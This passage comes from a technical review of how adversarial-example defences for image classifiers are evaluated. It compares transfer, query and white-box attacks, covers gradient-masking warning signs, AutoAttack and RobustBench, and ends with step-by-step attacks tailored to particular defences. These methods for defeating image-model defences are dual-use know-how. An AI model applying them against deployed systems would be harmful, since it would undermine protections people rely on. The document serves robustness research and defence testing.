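The defence in second place combined random resizing and padding with ensemble adversarial training, a method from Tramèr and colleagues. It trains a network partly on one-step adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, so the network can't weaken these examples by masking its own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues claimed that the method improves resistance to black-box attacks, but did not claim that it protects against white-box attacks.

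The designers of the random resizing defence had also, in effect, tested it with a transfer attack. Their substitute averaged over 21 fixed combinations of size and position. Uesato and colleagues point out that an adversarial example made on this substitute may fit those 21 combinations too closely to fool the defence under a new random one. Athalye and colleagues later improved on the attack by sampling new sizes and positions.

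Uesato and colleagues nevertheless count both the guided denoiser and ensemble adversarial training as progress against black-box attackers. But the competition's attackers couldn't query the defences, and an attacker who can train a substitute on a system's outputs has a much better chance of fooling it.

### Nine defences against a better-informed attacker

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, gave the attacker some or all of the defence's training pictures. The attacker discards the original labels, queries the defence for new ones, and then trains a substitute with four rounds of Papernot and colleagues' method. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, this takes hundreds of thousands of queries. Mahmood and colleagues call the attack adaptive because the substitute adapts to the defence's answers, although the attacker doesn't need to know how the defence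 works.

They tested nine defences in this way on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Of the six white-box attacks they ran on the substitutes, MIM worked best against undefended networks. It works like repeated FGSM but carries part of each step's direction into the next. The table gives accuracy under MIM when the attacker has all the training pictures.

| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
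|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Buffer zones (BUZz-8) | Refuses to answer unless several networks agree | 75.7% | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| The Odds are Odd | Flags suspicious pictures by adding noise to copies | 71.4% | 57.8% | 13.5% |
| Barrage of random transforms (BaRT-4) | Applies randomly chosen image transformations | 75.1% | 44.3% | 38.4% |
| Feature distillation | Compresses the picture | 71.3% | 39.7% | 6.8% |
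| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the picture with networks | 88.5% | 34.3% | 18.5% |
| Distribution classifier | Classifies the spread of scores over random resizings | 83.2% | 24.9% | 10.0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Represents each class by a code word | 89.1% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their scores | 94.3% | 14.7% | 10.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | Replaces the activation function with a discontinuous one | 87.5% | 13.5% | 6.3% |

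On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over no defence. The seven differed between the datasets because the Odds defence helped only on CIFAR-10 and the random transforms did better on Fashion-MNIST. Two defences lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than ten points compared with no defence. One, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients by design, and its designers had claimed that it also resists transfer attacks better than ordinary networks.

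The highest scores need some care because an attack counts as a failure whenever the defence refuses to answer. This is why buffer zones score much better on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. A defence that refused every picture would score 100% under attack. Refusals also weaken the attack itself, since Mahmood and colleagues trained their substitutes only on pictures that the defence had labelled, which they note deprives the attacker of data. The Odds defence benefits from the same scoring rule, and white-box attacks had already exposed flaws in its statistical test.

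The table below shows how much the result depends on the substitute. Each row uses the same undefended CIFAR-10 network and MIM attack, but a substitute trained in a different way.

| Training pictures the attacker has | Labels used to train the substitute | Accuracy of the undefended network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The network's own answers | 79.3% |
| 25% | The network's own answers | 59.7% |
| 50% | The network's own answers | 42.6% |
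| 100% | The original labels | 38.4% |
| 100% | The network's own answers | 25.9% |

*Stochastic Substitute Training* reran Papernot and colleagues' attack on a CIFAR-10 defence, but started the substitute's training with only 150 pictures. That may be enough for handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 it would probably do little harm even to an undefended network. Even with 500 starting pictures, an undefended network looks more robust under this attack than the best defended models do under strong attacks.

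Even the strongest of these substitutes was a small network with four convolutional layers, while the undefended target had 56 layers. A white-box attack would almost certainly have brought the undefended target's accuracy close to zero. The accuracy figures for the defended networks may be too high by at least as much.

### Transfer attacks on adversarially trained networks

Researchers have since found much better ways to make adversarial examples transfer, but they have mostly tested them on undefended networks. *RobustBlack* compares 13 transfer and query attacks on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Two of the best are LGV, which continues training a substitute and collects many slightly different versions of it, and BASES, which combines ten substitutes and adjusts the weight given to each based on the target's outputs. On an undefended ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, LGV succeeded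 on about 90% of pictures and BASES on 81%.

On a ResNet-50 with ordinary adversarial training, each of these attacks succeeded on about 3% of pictures. Square Attack, which uses no substitute, was the best of the 13 attacks and succeeded on 16%. AutoAttack, which has access to the weights, succeeded on 43.8%. LGV therefore found adversarial examples for roughly one in fifteen of the pictures that AutoAttack could break.

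The researchers gave the transfer attacks five times as many steps, but the attacks' success rates against the adversarially trained network rose by a few points at most, because extra steps only improve the solution on the substitute model.

Attacks succeeded more often when the substitute was better matched to the target. Against Swin-L, an adversarially trained transformer and the strongest network in the comparison, BASES succeeded on 1.3% of pictures with ordinary substitutes and on 12.6% after the researchers added an adversarially trained one. The new substitute was a smaller version of the same design, from the same research team, so it was about as similar to the target as an attacker could hope for. GHOST, another transfer attack, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% with an adversarially trained substitute of a different design. Against the undefended ResNet-50, adversarially trained substitutes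 lowered the success rate from 49% to 18% for GHOST and from 81% to 18% for BASES. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their benchmark.

A good defence can also look weak if it resembles the attacker's substitute model. One of the defended models mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. It ranked second against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks worked better against it than against networks with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect this happened because their ordinary substitute models resembled the ordinary network in the mix.

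*RobustBlack* concludes that simple adversarial training is enough against most current black-box attacks, at least when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 4/255. Its results support this for the attacks it tests, most of which use ordinary substitutes. But the increase from 1.3% to 12.6% came from a change that any attacker could make with a public model.

### How to run a fair transfer test

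Carlini and colleagues advise making the substitute as similar to the defended model as possible and training it on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an existing network, they suggest starting with that network. The guided denoiser passed a test that used this substitute, so the original network can only be a starting point. A closer substitute would have been the same classifier with a second denoiser, trained in the same way as the first.

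They also recommend using an adversarially trained substitute, and adversarial examples that fool several substitutes at once. In RobustBlack's results, the kind of substitute that works best on undefended networks does badly on adversarially trained ones, and vice versa, so one kind isn't enough. An adversarial example that fools several networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

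The examples should fool the substitute with high confidence. Suppose that, in some direction, the substitute's label changes once every pixel has moved by 0.010 and the target's label changes at 0.013. An attack that stops as soon as it has fooled the substitute will fail on the target, while one that continues to the full limit of 0.031 will fool both. One of the six attacks Mahmood and colleagues tested, Carlini–Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works. It left the undefended CIFAR-10 network at 98.6% accuracy, whereas MIM, using the same substitute, cut it to 25.9%. A paper that reported only the Carlini–Wagner attack could have made almost any network look robust. Running the same transfer attack on an undefended network is an easy way to notice this problem.

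Finally, Carlini and colleagues say testers should check that the transfer attack succeeds less often than white-box attacks. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 passes this check, because AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of pictures and every attack that used a substitute succeeded on less than 4%. The digit network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15 fails it, because the white-box attack succeeded 10.1% of the time and the transfer attack 38.5%.

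## What it shows when a black-box attack beats a white-box one

A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and send the same queries as a black-box attacker, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a black-box attack finds an adversarial example that a white-box attack missed, the white-box attack was not the best one, and the usual explanation is gradient masking. Researchers often use this argument to decide whether to believe a defence's robust accuracy.

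### Checking each step

The white-box attacker has the advantage only if both attackers use the same pictures, the same ε and the same definition of success. A shared definition of success matters most when a defence makes random choices. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a classifier whose randomness made it misclassify unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker who submits one unaltered picture up to 100 times, stopping at the first wrong answer, has a better than 99% chance of success. A white-box attack that gets only one attempt would look weaker, even with a perfectly good gradient.

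The next step can be written as a formula. Let W be the set of all white-box attacks and B the set of all black-box attacks, and let s_a(x) be 1 if attack a finds an adversarial example for picture x and 0 otherwise. Since W contains every attack in B,

$$\max_{a \in W} s_a(x) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in B} s_a(x)$$

The best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack, but a tester runs one particular white-box attack, such as PGD with 20 steps, which may not beat a particular query attack. As an example, Tramèr and colleagues suggest rounding an undefended network's logits very finely. The gradient is then zero or undefined, so PGD fails, but estimating the slope from queries still works, as it does with Goodfellow's staircase.

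The reverse result, a white-box attack beating a black-box one, does not show that the white-box attack is optimal. If PGD finds an adversarial example for an image on which the black-box attack failed, the black-box attack was not optimal on that image, but PGD may still have missed adversarial examples for many other images.

Gradient masking is only one possible reason for PGD's failure. The tester may have used too few steps or attacked the wrong model, as the designers of the guided denoiser did, or the attack code may have a bug. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found such a bug in the PGD programs of the four most widely used attack libraries. These programs returned the last picture of the search even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. Whatever the reason, the robust accuracy measured with PGD is too high.

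### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that suggest a gradient attack isn't working:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. If FGSM beats PGD, PGD has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't reach 100% success, although the attacker could replace the whole picture.
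4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks don't. The test is to try 100,000 or more random points within ε.
5. Increasing ε doesn't increase success, although a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one did.

Designers can overlook these signs in their own results. One group, whose defence used error-correcting codes, reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 and presented the fall in accuracy up to that point as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because an attacker at that limit can turn every picture the same grey, and no classifier could then keep 40% accuracy. They found that the defence computed logarithms in a numerically unstable way. After they repaired this and strengthened the attack, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was under 5%, compared with the 57% originally reported.

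Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. For example, some networks trained on FGSM examples have misleading gradients but resist FGSM and fail completely under PGD, which is the reverse of the first sign. Gomes therefore also treats a large gap between a one-step attack and stronger attacks as suspicious.

### Why the comparison must be made image by image

A black-box attack can find adversarial examples that a white-box attack misses, even if it breaks fewer pictures in total. Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly, PGD breaks 60 of them, and a query attack breaks 50. If only 20 of the query attack's 50 pictures are among PGD's 60, PGD has missed adversarial examples for 30 pictures, and robust accuracy is at most 10%, not 40%. With the same totals, if all 50 are among the 60, the query attack has found nothing new.

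If a black-box attack breaks more pictures than a white-box one, the totals alone show a problem with the white-box attack. For example, if the query attack breaks 60 pictures and PGD breaks 50, PGD must have missed at least 10 that can be broken.

Uesato and colleagues compared PGD and SPSA on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. PGD must therefore have succeeded where SPSA failed on about 4.2%. Counting the successes of both attacks would lower the robust accuracy only from 47% to 46.8%.

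This is how a healthy model should look, although Uesato and colleagues call the result "far from conclusive". They cite Mądry and colleagues' random restarts, and a study that found PGD nearly optimal on small networks, as further evidence that PGD is close to optimal on networks like this one.

### k-winners-take-all

Chang Xiao and co-authors designed the k-winners-take-all defence to make gradients useless. After each layer, the network keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the outputs (5.0, 3.9, 4.0) become (5.0, 0, 4.0). If a tiny change to the picture raises the middle output to 4.1, they become (5.0, 4.1, 0). Such jumps occur throughout the network, so the loss stays roughly constant over a very small region and then changes abruptly. The gradient is the slope within the current region, so it gives no information about the next jump.

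The designers claimed 52.4% accuracy for an adversarially trained version on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Croce and Hein attacked it with the four attacks in AutoAttack:

| Attack | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | White-box | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | White-box | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, ratio loss | White-box | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | Black-box | 20.44% |
| All four, picture by picture | – | 18.50% |

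FAB had no success, and Square Attack did better than every white-box attack. Its result and the combined figure imply that it broke between 11.9% and 13.8% of the test pictures after the better version of Auto-PGD had failed on them. But gradient attacks broke 1.94% of the pictures on which Square Attack failed.

Square Attack had not reached its limit either. When Croce and Hein ran it with 10,000 queries and ten random restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

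Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy under attack almost to zero by averaging out the jumps. At each step, they estimated the average slope around the current picture from 20,000 random perturbations, each with a typical size of 8/255 per pixel value. Over 100 steps, this takes two million evaluations per picture. Accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained version, and from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for a version without adversarial training. Adversarial training alone usually keeps more than 40% on CIFAR-10, so adding the defence made the adversarially trained network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues describe their attack as black-box, but the formula they print averages the network's own gradients, which only a white-box attacker could compute.

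The designers had run a black-box test, a transfer attack using adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy of the network. They argued that this was the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if they were trained from different random weights. According to them, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. A query attack on the real network would have been a much better test.

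### When the black-box attack underestimates the problem

The CIFAR-10 model that scored 89.48% under one gradient loss and 0.00% under another was a defence by Tianyu Pang and co-authors. Their network turns a picture into a list of numbers that represents a point in space, then chooses the class whose fixed target point is nearest.

The designers computed logits from the distances to these targets. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. Logits this far apart mask the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so they replaced that loss with the squared distance to a wrong class's target,

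$$L(x) = \lVert g(x) - \mu_i \rVert_2^2$$

where g(x) is the picture's point and μ_i the target of wrong class i. Minimising this for each wrong class in turn reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 35.82% under Square Attack, compared with 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 53.66% of the pictures. A tester who ran only these two attacks would know that something was seriously wrong with the gradient attack, but might report 35.82% as the corrected robust accuracy, when the true figure was zero.

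The comparison could also have missed the problem. The designers had reported 31.4% accuracy under their own attacks, lower than the 35.82% under Square Attack. A tester comparing these two figures would have seen a white-box attack beating a black-box one and found no sign of gradient masking.

### When both attacks fail

Gomes compared PGD and SPSA on two published CIFAR-10 defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, and used AutoAttack as the reference. SPSA ran for 15 steps with 256 samples per step.

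| Defence | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

SPSA and PGD agree to within half a point, but both overstate the robust accuracy by at least 28 points, so taking their agreement as confirmation would be a serious mistake. Other checks did suggest that accuracy was overstated. Doubling ε to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by only 3.5 points for Adversarial Interpolation and 6 points for Feature Scatter, and Adversarial Interpolation still had 4.0% accuracy when PGD had no limit on perturbation size.

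Using a stronger query attack helps, but not always. Croce and Hein tested both of these defences with Square Attack, which did about five points better than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on each. For two other adversarially trained networks, the same comparison gave no warning:

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
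| Sensible adversarial learning | 56.64% | 61.30% | 34.22% |

In both rows the white-box attack is about five points stronger, which is the healthy pattern. The designers had reported 58.6% and 57.23%, close to the Auto-PGD figures, but the true robust accuracies are at least 29 and 23 points lower. An image-by-image comparison might have revealed part of this gap, if Square Attack broke images that Auto-PGD missed.

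### Square Attack on handwritten digits

A black-box attack can also beat white-box attacks on a defence that works. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST models at ε = 0.3. Square Attack left the lowest accuracy on eight of them and tied with a gradient attack at 0.00% on the ninth. On the 40 other models in the same evaluation, which used larger or more complex images, Square Attack was the strongest attack only against k-winners-take-all.

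Some of these MNIST models use methods that were not designed to hide gradients. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 90.57% accuracy under the best gradient attack and 88.56% under Square Attack. The gradient attacks were not optimal, but as far as anyone knows, they overstated the network's robust accuracy by only a few points.

The gradient attack's error was provably small for Zhang and colleagues' certified network. The best gradient attack left 94.88% accuracy and Square Attack left 93.97%, so the second warning sign was present. But the certified accuracy is 93.32%, which proves that the gradient attack's figure was too high by at most 1.56 points. When a black-box attack wins, the gradient attack has missed something, but the number of pictures it missed matters more.

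### Why passing the checklist is not enough

Many researchers have turned Athalye and colleagues' warning signs into a test that a defence can pass. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), such checks have become a requirement in research on random defences. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers as examples of this trend and give a counterexample.

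Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, or PNI, which adds random noise inside a network in amounts learned during training. The paper that introduced PNI reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without PNI on ImageNet photographs. They then attacked the networks with ten-step PGD, first using ordinary gradients and then using gradients averaged over samples of the noise (25 for the convolutional network and 5 for the transformer).

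| Network | ε | No PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

PNI appears to improve robustness by up to ten points under ordinary PGD, but lowers it when the attack averages over the noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same pattern in all 16 PNI networks they tested. They relied on the original paper's claim that PNI passes the checklist and did not repeat the five checks on their own networks, so the counterexample isn't quite complete. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

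Randomness probably helps a defence pass the second check because it weakens query attacks too. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that black-box attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles that mask gradients. Croce and Hein attacked one randomised ensemble that classified 82.39% of unaltered pictures correctly. Auto-PGD with averaged gradients reduced this to 48.81%, but Square Attack only to 78.61%, even though they had adapted it to average over 20 answers. (They also gave it fewer steps than usual, because averaging takes longer.)

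When a black-box attack is weaker than white-box attacks, recent papers still treat this as evidence that the gradients are sound. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does so for a new defence, against which the black-box Square Attack was weaker than three gradient attacks. It also checks that the attacks get stronger with more steps and a larger ε. This strengthens the case, but all the attacks could still be weak.

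*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) concludes that several types of model have no gradient masking because SPSA was weaker than PGD. Its SPSA attack used 16 samples per step for most models, whereas Uesato and colleagues used 8,192. The pictures have 784 pixels, and if all the slopes are about equally steep, the typical error in an estimate from 16 samples is about seven times the slope. Such an attack should lose to PGD on most models, whether or not PGD is close to optimal. SPSA did beat PGD on one type of model, which the paper therefore reports as having masked gradients, and that result is much more convincing than the others.

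*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) describes a malware defence that kept the success rate of Square Attack to 24.3% with at most 5,000 queries, and that of HopSkipJump to 18.7% with at most 3,000. Gradient attacks had similar success rates, which the paper interprets as "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". The success rates of PGD and SPSA were just as close to each other on Feature Scatter.

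*Fluently Lying* (2026), which studies an object detector, argues against obfuscated gradients partly because transfer attacks had almost no effect while white-box attacks had a large one. It leaves query attacks to future work. The designers of k-winners-take-all had also used only transfer attacks as their black-box test. *Fluently Lying* does have some better evidence, because its white-box attack kept getting stronger as the number of steps grew from 10 to 100.

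### Examining the attack directly

A black-box attack can reveal that a gradient attack failed, but not why. Pintor and colleagues look for the cause in the gradient attack itself. Their program records what happens during the search and checks for six kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the program checks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth stand-in for the troublesome step |
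| Unreliable gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the picture | Average over random samples |
| Discarded success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a different picture that fails | Return the best picture found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps contributed 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
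| Wrong model attacked | The picture fools the substitute but not the target | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Trapped search | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The last check is the same as Athalye and colleagues' third warning sign. The others give a tester information that accuracy figures can't. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the original attack on k-winners-take-all, the network kept 67% accuracy. The program detected an unreliable loss around all ten pictures it checked for this problem. It also showed that on 23% of the test pictures the attack had found an adversarial example and then discarded it. Returning those examples would have lowered accuracy to about 44% without any change to the gradient. Averaging over 2,000 samples and running more steps brought accuracy down to 9%. Two of the indicators still gave warnings for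 some pictures after these repairs. Those warnings were correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced such a network's accuracy to below 1%.

Pintor and colleagues examined seven defences in this way, using 100 test pictures for each. Every original attack triggered at least one indicator. The defences' accuracy ranged from 32% to 95% under the original attacks and was 9% or less under the repaired ones. As controls, they tested an undefended network and an adversarially trained one with a sound attack, which triggered no indicators. But they chose most of the seven defences because other researchers had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the indicators would have caught known mistakes, but weaker evidence of how many unknown ones they would catch.

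RobustBench instead flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack, a black-box attack, gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues object that this can't catch every flawed evaluation, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation. Their indicators need no query attack and can be used to choose a repair. But the indicators detect only known kinds of failure, whereas a successful query attack proves that the gradient attack missed something, even if nobody yet knows why. They also warn that a stronger attack may still exist when no indicator is triggered.

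The indicators may give false alarms too. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six well-regarded defences, and the attack failed on some pictures for every defence, even with no limit on the perturbation. They concluded that the robustness evaluations of all six were unreliable. One of the six was an adversarially trained network by Yair Carmon and co-authors. Pintor's team checked ten pictures on it, and the unlimited attack failed on three or four of them, depending on the loss. But when Gomes ran ordinary PGD on Carmon's network without a limit, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. The warning about that network probably reflects a weakness in how Auto-PGD searches without a limit, and gives little reason to doubt the defence.

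## Standard attack suites and attacks tailored to the defence

Since no single attack works on every model, a tester can either run the same varied set of attacks on every defence or study one defence closely and design an attack for it.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, the best-known fixed set of attacks, because even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines sometimes tested their defences badly. They blamed this on the lack of a test that works on a new defence without tuning.

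### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, always with the same settings:

| Attack | Type | What it looks for | Effort per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | White-box | The highest loss within ε | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, ratio loss | White-box | Each of nine wrong labels in turn | 9 runs of 100 steps |
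| FAB | White-box | The smallest change that gives each of nine wrong labels | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Black-box | Any wrong label, using scores only | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

In ordinary PGD, the tester has to choose a step size, and a poor choice can ruin the attack. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel value across its whole allowed range, and then checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check, unless it already halved the step size at that check. After each halving, it goes back to the best picture found so far.

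These rules help only a little by themselves. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best of the six and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the ratio loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, lowered the average to 48.53%.

Targeting each wrong label separately can lower measured accuracy further. Sensible adversarial learning was one of the defences that had looked misleadingly robust against both Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack. Its accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted ratio loss and 35.93% under the targeted version.

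FAB searches for the nearest image with a different label, so it doesn't depend on a loss that may be badly scaled. It was the strongest of the four attacks on Atzmon's network with the large logits. The suite includes Square Attack for models whose gradients mislead the other three attacks.

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Since the tester has no settings to choose, two teams that run it on the same model should get almost the same result.

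### What it found on 49 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the designers'. They had run PGD from 180 starting points with 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

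Some designers had tested their defences on only part of the test set, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance. But chance can't explain gaps of 10 points or more, or why nearly every difference went in the same direction.

The next table compares the four attacks. The middle column counts the models whose accuracy under that attack alone was lower than their designers had reported. The last column gives the attack's worst result relative to the best of the four on the same model.

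| Attack | Beat the reported figure | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, ratio loss | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Most of the improvement over the original papers therefore came from a better white-box attack. Still, a single run of Square Attack would have shown the designers of 17 of these models, about a third, that their figures were too high. The 17 include all nine MNIST models and eight of the other 40.

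Square Attack's largest shortfall was on a CIFAR-10 defence by Alvin Chan and co-authors. It left the model with 71.43% accuracy, while targeted Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 0.53%. A tester who used only the black-box attack would have thought this defence was among the best.

Square Attack adds almost nothing to the other attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Targeted Auto-PGD alone reduced the accuracy of Carmon's CIFAR-10 network to 59.54%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 59.53%, a difference of one image in 10,000. Square Attack does matter on models such as k-winners-take-all, and a tester can't know in advance which kind of model they have, so it makes sense to run it every time.

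### RobustBench

RobustBench, which grew out of a leaderboard kept by AutoAttack's designers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It is meant to separate real progress from overestimated robustness in a field with more than 3,000 papers. Its leaderboard covers more than 120 models under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, with a separate test for common kinds of image damage. Anyone can download more than 80 of the models and load each with one line of code, which makes it easy to try new attacks on them.

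A common test makes results from different years comparable. The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation at ε = 8/255 had 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the leading model in June 2026 had 73.71%. The 14-point rise can't come from weaker testing, as it could if each team had chosen its own test.

Because AutoAttack may not suit every defence, the RobustBench leaderboard is meant for models that have usable gradients, make no random choices and don't run an optimisation procedure for each input. Its maintainers argue that, with these restrictions, one can mostly measure robustness accurately without tailored attacks, which take a lot of time and can't be standardised. They also worry that designers may adapt their defences to AutoAttack, so they invite outsiders to submit tailored attacks, and they want the leaderboard to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for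 each model.

### Thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues tailored an attack to each of thirteen defences, which they chose from three leading machine-learning conferences to cover different ideas. Nearly all the designers had already tried attacks adapted to their own defences, which was rare a few years earlier. The new attacks still lowered the robustness of all thirteen. Twelve of the design teams replied when told of the results, and all twelve accepted them.

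Four of the image defences, one of them in two versions, illustrate the range. All figures are for CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.01 for ensemble diversity and ε = 8/255 for the others.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their scores | 48% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the picture | 50% | 32% |
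| ME-Net, without it | The same | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other pictures and averages the scores | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses a detector for each class to reject suspicious pictures | 30% | 11% |

Some of these results took little ingenuity. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity used ten PGD steps of ε/10 each, so an attack starting from the original image could change a pixel by the full ε only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps brought it down to 10%. A fixed suite with a sensible step-size rule would probably have caught this mistake.

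A model can remain partly robust after an attack breaks its defence. Mixup inference, for example, added blending to an adversarially trained network that had 42.5% accuracy without it. The new attack removed nearly all of the apparent gain from blending, but the network kept its original robustness.

Other defences required attackers to choose the attack's objective more carefully. "The Odds are Odd" adds noise to copies of a picture and rejects the picture if its logits change in an unusual way. It can detect pictures made by PGD because the classifier tends to label them with abnormal confidence. It can also detect pictures from attacks that look for the smallest change, because noise easily pushes them back over the decision boundary.

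Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose an ordinary picture x_t from another class and searched for a change that gave the altered picture x′ the same logits z:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

The classifier then responds to the picture as it would to a normal picture of the wrong class. With a single source of noise, the detector caught 17% of these pictures. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. The designers had tried averaging too, but with the usual PGD loss, which still produced pictures on which the classifier was overconfident.

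### Query attacks for a tester who has the weights

An attack consists of a loss, which measures how close a picture is to fooling the defence, and an optimiser, which alters the picture to improve that loss. A tester with full access to the model can put anything into the loss, including a detector's internal scores, but doesn't have to optimise it with gradients. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying score-based or label-only methods when the loss is hard to differentiate. Score-based methods need only the value of the loss, and label-only methods need only a yes or no on whether the picture fools the defence.

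One of the thirteen defences, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", was especially hard to attack with gradients. It runs two checks on every picture. The first adds random noise and rejects the picture if the class probabilities change too much. The second runs an attack on the picture and rejects it if changing the label takes too many steps. Adversarial examples close to the decision boundary tend to fail the first check, and those far beyond it tend to fail the second.

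The designers had tried to get past both checks by adding four losses together, two of which required approximate gradients. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could satisfy all four at once. They used a much simpler search:

1. Run PGD for 100 steps to get an adversarial example x′ that the classifier labels with high confidence.
2. Blend it with the original picture x, using a fraction α of x′:

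$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

3. Run both checks on the blend halfway between the two pictures.
4. If only the step check fails, the blend is too far past the boundary, so move towards the original. If only the noise check fails, it is too close, so move towards x′.
5. Halve the remaining interval and repeat until both checks pass. If both fail at once, start again with a new x′.

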